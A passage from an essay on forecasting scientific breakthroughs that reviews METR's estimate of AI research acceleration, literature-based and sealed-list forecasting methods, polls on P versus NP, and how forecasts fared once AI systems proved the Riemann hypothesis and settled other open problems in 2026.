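If the methods would mislead only 2% of the time, it would be about 63%. Lifland and colleagues seem to have concluded mainly that their model was wrong, and they looked for reasons why.

METR's measurement is too uncertain to settle this. Its estimates of the overall acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and fall to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI alone accounts for a speedup of only about 1.3. Outsiders can't settle the question either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

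Still, the report triggered a warning defined in advance. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 set the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Critics mostly object to what the forecasters inferred from the sign. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Building an AI that matches top experts in every field may also require data from outside the laboratory, and METR's report does not address that step. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in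 the computing power for training.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of 20 months. Naam finds that the internal figure is also growing more slowly.

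The November forecast for the superhuman researcher is therefore better supported than the one for AI that matches experts everywhere. Moving the first date earlier after METR's report was reasonable. The second forecast depends on a further prerequisite, about which the forecasters learned almost nothing new.

### Early signs in the research literature

Other researchers look for precursors in scientific papers, which are available for every field. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, by Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), starts from the idea that breakthroughs often combine previously separate concepts. For each year from 1990 to 2023, they used OpenAlex, an open index of research, to build a network of quantum computing concepts, linking two concepts if enough papers that year dealt with both.

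They trained a model to predict which pairs would have a link one to five years later, and how strong it would be. One of the most useful clues was the Adamic–Adar index, which counts the neighbours that two concepts share and gives more weight to neighbours with few other links:

$$AA(u,v) = \sum_{w \in N(u) \cap N(v)} \frac{1}{\log |N(w)|}$$

Here *N*(*u*) is the set of concepts linked to *u*. Two concepts that are both linked to an obscure technique are more likely to become linked to each other than two that are both linked to "algorithm".

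The model's accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), was between 0.954 and 0.967 in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random pair that will have a link above a random pair that won't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's typical error in predicting the strength of a link grew from 57% one year ahead to 82% five years ahead.

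Those scores are high partly because some of the task is easy. At longer horizons, the strongest predictor was whether the link already existed, so part of the score comes from predicting that established combinations will continue. Despite the paper's title, Maillart and colleagues say they forecast precursors of breakthroughs. They have not yet tested whether the links they predict lead to important work more often than other links do.

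Forecasts like these can also easily look more accurate than they are if their makers test them on a past they already know. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a protocol to prevent this. The forecaster fixes a date, the candidate topics, a list of twenty picks and the rule for judging them, then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that any later change can be detected. A pick is a "champion" if its yearly number of papers triples within three years and reaches 100, and a failure if the number falls by at least 30%.

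Gracia applied the rule to his own detector, using 40 million records from the medical database PubMed. These are the results for 120 picks, twenty for each year from 2017 to 2022:

| | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Random picks from the detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The detector | 85 | 3 |

The best possible score was 114 champions. But Gracia developed the detector while knowing how these topics had turned out, and his company keeps the method secret. The real test will be six sealed lists, with results due in early 2029 and early 2030. Gracia found only one earlier project that had fixed its criteria and then judged them on later data. In that project, 27% of flagged topics succeeded, against a base rate of 13.5%. That result is useful but much weaker than most results on known data.

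### A growing topic is not a solved problem

Even if the sealed lists prove accurate, they will show only that someone can predict how many papers researchers will write on a topic. Many researchers may take up a topic because a solution is close, because money has become available or because it is fashionable. One of the detector's three failures was Covid-19, a topic that shrank after a surge of research.

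Gracia tested the difference on drugs. In hindsight, the detector dates the rise of sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C, to July 2011, 29 months before American regulators approved it. But he chose that case because it was famous, and many people wrote about drugs that failed too. When he took 125 drug molecules, of which 109 survived and 16 were abandoned, the strength of the early signal separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing. The estimate is rough because only 16 drugs were abandoned, but the signal doesn't reliably predict which drugs survive.

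Studies that begin with known breakthroughs can hide this problem. Gracia describes work at the US National Institutes of Health that found a characteristic citation pattern before 21 prize-winning discoveries. The pattern appeared, on average, more than five years before the papers announcing them. A forecaster also needs to know how often the pattern appears when no discovery follows. If it preceded all 21 discoveries but also appeared in 1,000 topics that produced none, a new topic with the pattern would have about a 2% chance of producing such a discovery.

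Growth in the number of papers can still be useful as a measure of effort. Suppose a problem has attracted 1,000 papers and normally gets 100 a year. By Sevilla and Erdil's rule, with papers standing in for effort, the chance of a solution in the next three years is 300/1,300, or 23%. If a forecaster learns that output will climb to 300 papers a year, for a three-year total of about 600, the chance rises to 600/1,600, or 38%. This estimate improves on the base rate, but a solution is still less likely than not, and the method works only when the effort shows up in papers. A company that sets thousands of AI agents to work on a conjecture may publish nothing until it has the proof.

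## How past forecasts of breakthroughs turned out

Forecasters have predicted breakthroughs both too early and too late, but the two errors come to light at different times. A forecast of a proof by 2019 is clearly wrong in 2020 if none has appeared, while a forecast of 2080 can't be shown to be too late until the proof arrives. So while a problem stays open, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong, and the people who study it look more and more optimistic. P versus NP is still open. AI solved several other famous problems in autumn 2026, and most forecasts for those turned out to be far too late.

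### Three polls on P versus NP

Gasarch (2002), in *The P=?NP Poll*, asked theorists when somebody would settle the question, and exactly 100 people replied. He repeated the poll with 152 people in 2011, which he describes in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, and with 124 in 2018. The columns give the years of publication:

| Expected date | 2002 poll | 2012 poll | 2019 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
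| 2002–2009 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2019 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2029 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| 2030–2039 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 2040–2049 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 2050–2059 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 2060–2099 | 5 | 28 | 12 |
| Before 2100, by Gasarch's count | 62 (62%) | 81 (53%) | 84 (66%) |
| Never | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| No answer or don't know | 21 | 8 | 0 |

(Gasarch's totals for the last two polls are slightly higher than the sums of the rows.)

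Seventeen of the 100 people in the first poll expected an answer before 2020, and all were wrong. They included Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, who expected a solution within ten years, and the mathematician László Lovász, who predicted 2017.

As a group, though, the respondents did rather well. Of the 79 who gave a date or said "never", 22% expected an answer by the end of 2019. That share is not a probability, but using it as one would have given a Brier score of 0.05. The 1% annual hazard rate estimated from old conjectures gives 17% for the same 18 years. Gott's rule gives 37% for a problem that was then 31 years old, so the poll was more accurate than the rule.

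Some theorists had been more optimistic earlier. In the second poll, Paul Beame recalled a 1986 magazine article in which two well-known researchers, Michael Sipser and Ronald Graham, expected an answer by 2000. Jeff Hirst remembered telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that somebody would solve the problem by 1990 "for sure", but by 2002 his estimate was 2100.

Stephen Fenner gave something closer to a distribution over dates. In 2002 he offered to bet $5,000 that the problem would still be open in 5 years, $1,000 for 10 years, $500 for 20 and $200 for 40. He would have won the first three. The shrinking stakes show that his confidence fell over time, but they can't be turned into probabilities because he named no odds.

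Beame effectively used Gott's rule. P versus NP was 40 years old in 2011, so he gave even odds that it would be resolved within another 40 years. He applied the same idea to the Unique Games Conjecture, then about ten years old, and expected somebody to find an algorithm within a decade that beat the limits it implied. Nobody did, and in 2026 OpenAI proved the conjecture true. A problem's age can suggest how long it will take to resolve, but not which answer is right.

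A few comments in the third poll, which Gasarch collected in 2018, look better now. Ryan Krusinga expected an answer sooner than most people did because he thought AI systems would become good enough to help with advanced proofs. Oliver Friedman expected a neural network to find a proof whose every step people could check without understanding why it was true. P versus NP is still open, but Friedman's prediction fairly describes what happened to the Riemann hypothesis.

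Forecasts of when a particular theorem will be proved sometimes come true. Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022) reports that in 1989 the number theorist Larry Washington expected a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within ten years. Andrew Wiles announced one in 1993 and repaired a gap in it the following year. One large prerequisite was already in place when Washington made his forecast, because Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that the theorem would follow from another conjecture. Asked about the Riemann hypothesis, Washington told Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog and is about ten years younger, that it would be solved in Gasarch's lifetime but not in his own.

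### Long-range panels and predictions of AI

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, in which panels of experts used the Delphi technique to date future developments. Enough time has passed to check many of the median dates:

| Development | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New organs through transplants or artificial parts | 1972 | First heart transplant in 1967, routine only in the 1980s |
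| Automated language translators | 1972 | Good general systems came in the 2010s |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | Depends on what counts as reliable |
| Controlled fusion power | Mid-1980s | Still no fusion power station |
| A machine that scores above 150 on intelligence tests | 1990 | Not before the 2020s |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | Mid-1990s | Not yet |

The panels predicted several developments too early when those developments depended on an idea nobody had yet. They did better on transplants, which surgeons were already attempting. The table's six rows are too few to measure the panels' overall accuracy, and the weather question fails the clairvoyance test because it is too vague for even someone who knew the future to answer. The panels were also asked only about developments the organisers had thought of, so their record can't show that they would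 have predicted others too late.

For *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predictions placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The two found no support for a popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

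A date about twenty years away is attractive to forecasters because it is close enough to be interesting but far enough away that they will seldom have to answer for it. But the cluster doesn't prove that the forecasts were empty, since someone who believes in a constant hazard rate should give the same wait every time. The form of the question may also be partly responsible. People give earlier dates when asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the typical answer to the first kind of question was 20 years, which is in the middle of the cluster. Most of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected also answered the question "when?".

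Predictions that had already failed also resembled the newer ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because only predictions with short waits had time to fail. A prediction made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years away, so the comparison leaves out anyone who predicted in 1970 that the breakthrough would come in 2030.

### What AI solved in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 6 October the company announced 722 manuscripts, each settling a well-known open problem, as Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

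One of the manuscripts came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians knew that each zero lies less than 1/2 away from that line, and the new result lowered that limit to 3/8. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that this result has most of the implications for number theory that a full proof would have. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

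The full proof came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Williams reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several proof checkers by the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the version of that problem with an outside force and the version without one as separate results, so a forecast that named only "Navier–Stokes" could have referred to either.

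### What forecasters had expected

Some of the earlier forecasts were about a solution by AI and others about a solution by anyone:

| Event | Who had to solve it | When people forecast it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-standing problem "such as a Millennium Prize problem" | AI | December 2024 | Median about 2054 |
| A Millennium Prize Problem | AI, or people with substantial help from AI | 2025 | 60% by 2040 |
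| A Millennium Prize Problem, with the proof in a peer-reviewed journal | AI operating independently | June 2026 | Median December 2035 |
| Another Millennium Prize Problem before 2028 | Anyone | By early 2025 | 58% |
| The next Millennium Prize Problem | Anyone | November 2025 | Median September 2031 |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Anyone | July 2025 | Median April 2044 |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Anyone | Days before the proof | Median 2035 |

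The first date is from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Todd compared it with what happened. The 60% is the median from the expert panel LEAP. The other forecasts are from the website Metaculus, where anyone can take part.

The widely quoted 2035 was the median forecast for the Metaculus question "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?" The question doesn't mention AI, so a human proof would have counted too. This makes the miss worse, because the median was nine years too late even though forecasters had allowed for a solution by either humans or AI.

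The other questions' conditions matter as much. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI work alone and that a journal accept the proof. Alpöge guided Claude through much of the Riemann proof, so it may not qualify. LEAP accepts substantial help from AI, but Murphy and colleagues set the first resolution date at the end of 2027, and the question resolves "no" if the Clay Mathematics Institute has not credibly reported a solution by then. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Unless it reports the solution sooner, forecasters who gave the 2027 question a low probability could be scored as right even though they failed to foresee the proof.

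Another question shows how narrow wording can make a forecast turn out right. In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 3% chance to *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* Their low forecast was right, but only because Anthropic found a proof first.

Metaculus forecasts also disagreed with each other. *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed at 58% with 182 forecasters. The page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) showed a separate question about the next solution, on which 61 forecasters gave only a 25% chance by October 2028. The same page showed a date of 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, though another group of Metaculus forecasters had said 2044 a few months earlier. Different people answered at different times, but someone quoting "the Metaculus forecast" could have picked the date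 that best suited their argument.

### Dates that moved the wrong way

Several of the forecasts got worse as the breakthrough approached. In January 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question about an AI working independently was December 2033, and the forecast chance of it happening before 2030 was 39%. By June 2026, the median had moved two years later and the chance had fallen to 26.5%. AI researchers' forecasts also moved later. In the 2023 survey, VentureBeat reported, they expected AI to solve such a problem in 27 years, or by 2050. A year later, their estimate was about 2054.

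Years without news should push a forecast date back a little, but during these years AI was rapidly getting better at mathematics. The Metaculus movement may mean little, because only 14 to 20 people were forecasting and different people may have joined or left. But a market of similar size also moved the wrong way. In *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the probability of "no proof" rose from 75% when 16 people had traded to 86% when 20 had.

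Direct tests of AI can also mislead forecasters, because a failure shows only what one model could do at the time. According to Scientific American, Anthropic's researchers prompted Claude earlier in 2026 to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, and it quickly gave up and turned to a related question. A forecaster could easily have taken this as evidence that a proof was far away, even though a stronger model was only months off.

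The clearest warning was the result of 6 October. Alpöge's account of the proof, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, begins with an OpenAI announcement on that date and ends with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November, so someone monitoring precursors had six weeks' notice. Metaculus forecasters did respond to the year's events, moving their median from the 2040s in July to 2035 by November. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their forecasts, so the active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

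### Medians and whole distributions

The date distributions did much better than the medians taken from them. The July 2025 forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, displayed beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), had a median of April 2044, but the middle half of the distribution ran from June 2030 to February 2075. So forecasters gave a 25% chance of a proof within five years. If we spread that chance over the five years with a constant hazard rate *h*, then

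$$h = \frac{-\ln 0.75}{4.95} \approx 5.8\% \text{ a year}$$

and the chance of a proof by 20 November 2026 was about 8%. The forecasters may have put less than that on the first year and a half, and nobody can tell from the quartiles. But an 8% event is only a moderate surprise, and the 1% hazard rate for conjectures would have given it 1.4%. A planner who looked only at the median would have expected another 17 years after the proof had in fact arrived. One who looked at the lower quartile would have prepared for 2030.

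The same calculation for LEAP's question, from mid-2025 to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result that September, gives a probability of 7% for the median expert. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less by 2040, which implies at most 3% by the time of the result. Another quarter gave at least 81% by 2040, which implies 12% or more. The confident quarter's forecasts implied about four times the probability that the sceptical quarter's did, although hardly anyone can have thought a solution likely so soon.

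Very confident forecasts over short periods did worst. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, asked for the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window, gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its estimate was below even the historical base rate of 1% a year, which implies 0.11% over 40 days, and it had no evidence that could justify going lower. The rate implied by the 2025 Metaculus forecast gives 0.6% for the same period. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's largest error was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about such a short window when they have heard that something has happened.

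### Who came closest, and why

The best forecast in the table was the 58% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved before 2028, but the page gives no reasons for it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". After the Riemann proof, an anonymous reader of Aaronson's blog said he had won a one-penny bet that a proof would come by the end of 2027.

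The reasons LEAP's panelists gave are more informative than these names. Panelists with high forecasts often cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising scores on FrontierMath. Sceptics replied that school students can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium Prize Problem can take a whole career.

The sceptics were right that the two kinds of problem differ, but they overestimated how long AI would need to get from one to the other. Roman Sauer, another respondent in Proofs and Prompts, described a trick he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun. Hannah Alpert extended that paper's results in a second paper. Sauer then found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two completely unrelated problems. Some of the missing ideas were therefore already in the literature. A person has to know both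 fields to connect them, but a model trained on almost everything written can try the combination immediately. Forecasters who estimated how many careers a proof would take were assuming that the work would proceed at the old human pace.

A base rate would not have helped much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer brings up the obvious one, that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems. By mid-2025 the seven had been open for a combined total of about 154 years. One solution in that time is a rate of 0.65% a year for each problem, or 3.9% a year for the remaining six together, which gives a 45% chance of another solution by the end of 2040. LEAP's median of 60% was higher, even though it counted only solutions that involved AI. The median expert had therefore already allowed for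 a considerable speed-up, but still expected far too little progress.

### Did FrontierMath give a warning?

FrontierMath was the closest thing forecasters had to an indicator. In September 2025, the best model scored 24.8% on its three main tiers. LEAP's median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

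Part of the mistake was in how people extended the curve. Todd, whose own forecasts were too low, says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. The odds of solving a problem are a better scale than the percentage. They doubled in roughly four months, from 0.33 in September 2025 to 0.67 in December. A score of 94% means odds of 15.7, which is another

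$$\log_2 \frac{15.7}{0.67} \approx 4.6 \text{ doublings}$$

At four months each, the score would have reached 94% in mid-2027. That date was still too late, but by less than a year, and anyone could have calculated it in January 2026.

Earlier FrontierMath scores could therefore be used to forecast later ones, but it was much less clear what a score of 94% would mean for open problems. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because he didn't expect FrontierMath to saturate so soon and partly because he thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and truly new insights. He could have avoided the first mistake with better extrapolation. He had no data on the gap, since nobody had ever watched a system go from one kind of problem to the other. The score reached 94% by the same month as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes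 result, so anyone who had waited for the benchmark to saturate would have had almost no warning of that result.

### Famous misses

Collecting only forecasters' worst errors can make them look hopeless. Häggström notes that about a month before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested 2050. In 2024, Marcus had criticised an OpenAI employee for even suggesting the ambition. People remember such forecasts because they were so wrong, but tend to forget unremarkable forecasts that were right. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025, and it did not.

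The surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. VentureBeat's summary of the 2023 survey covers 39 tasks, and respondents gave all but four of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Of the four exceptions, solving a long-standing mathematical problem had the latest date. Anyone who judges the survey by that task alone is using the forecast that had the most room to be too late. Respondents also expected AI to need 17 years before it could install the wiring in a new house, but that forecast has not become widely known as a mistake. A fair test would grade the forecasts for all 39 tasks, including those where AI has progressed more slowly than predicted.

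OpenAI's list of problems that its models solved doesn't show how many similar ones they failed on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be better evidence, because people named the problem beforehand. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved Millennium Prize Problems. He complains that many people now deny ever having doubted it and name some new achievement that would impress them. A warning sign is therefore useful only if somebody writes down in advance what they will conclude from it.

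### One jump in the rate of discovery

The 722 results of 6 October had a common cause, which was that AI had become very good at finding proofs, so they are not 722 independent pieces of evidence that forecasters of mathematics predict results too late. A forecaster who didn't foresee that development missed all of them, while one who expected it for a bad reason would have seemed skilled on hundreds of forecasts.

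The episode does show that the hazard rate for open problems can rise enormously within a year. A forecast based on the history of conjectures should have included some chance of this, and so should a forecast for any field where machines might soon do most of the work. It is much harder to say how large that chance should be. Mathematics has seen one jump of this size, and we can't infer from one case how often such jumps happen or when the next will come in biology or physics.

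Within a week of the Riemann proof, traders raised the price of a bet that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. To justify that rise, the proof would have to be at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP was going to be resolved by then as if it wasn't. A proof in number theory is probably not such strong evidence, because mathematicians have shown that whole families of methods can't settle P versus NP. Mowshowitz, who is far from sceptical about AI, called the move an overreaction, though he also thought that 5% had been too low.

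Some people instead concluded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everybody thought. Häggström quotes a reply from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who accepted the point but added that radically better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. Both explanations fit the evidence, so a proof in 2026 should raise a forecaster's estimate of AI's ability and lower their estimate of the problem's difficulty. One case can't determine how much each estimate should change.

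How far the lesson applies to other fields probably depends on how easily people can check the results. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can definitely be tested. A computer can check a proof in Lean or a plan for stacking blocks, so a model can make millions of attempts and keep the ones that succeed. Nobody can check in that way whether a robot will run a stranger's household well for a year, so the Riemann hypothesis proof is a much weaker reason to expect such a robot soon.
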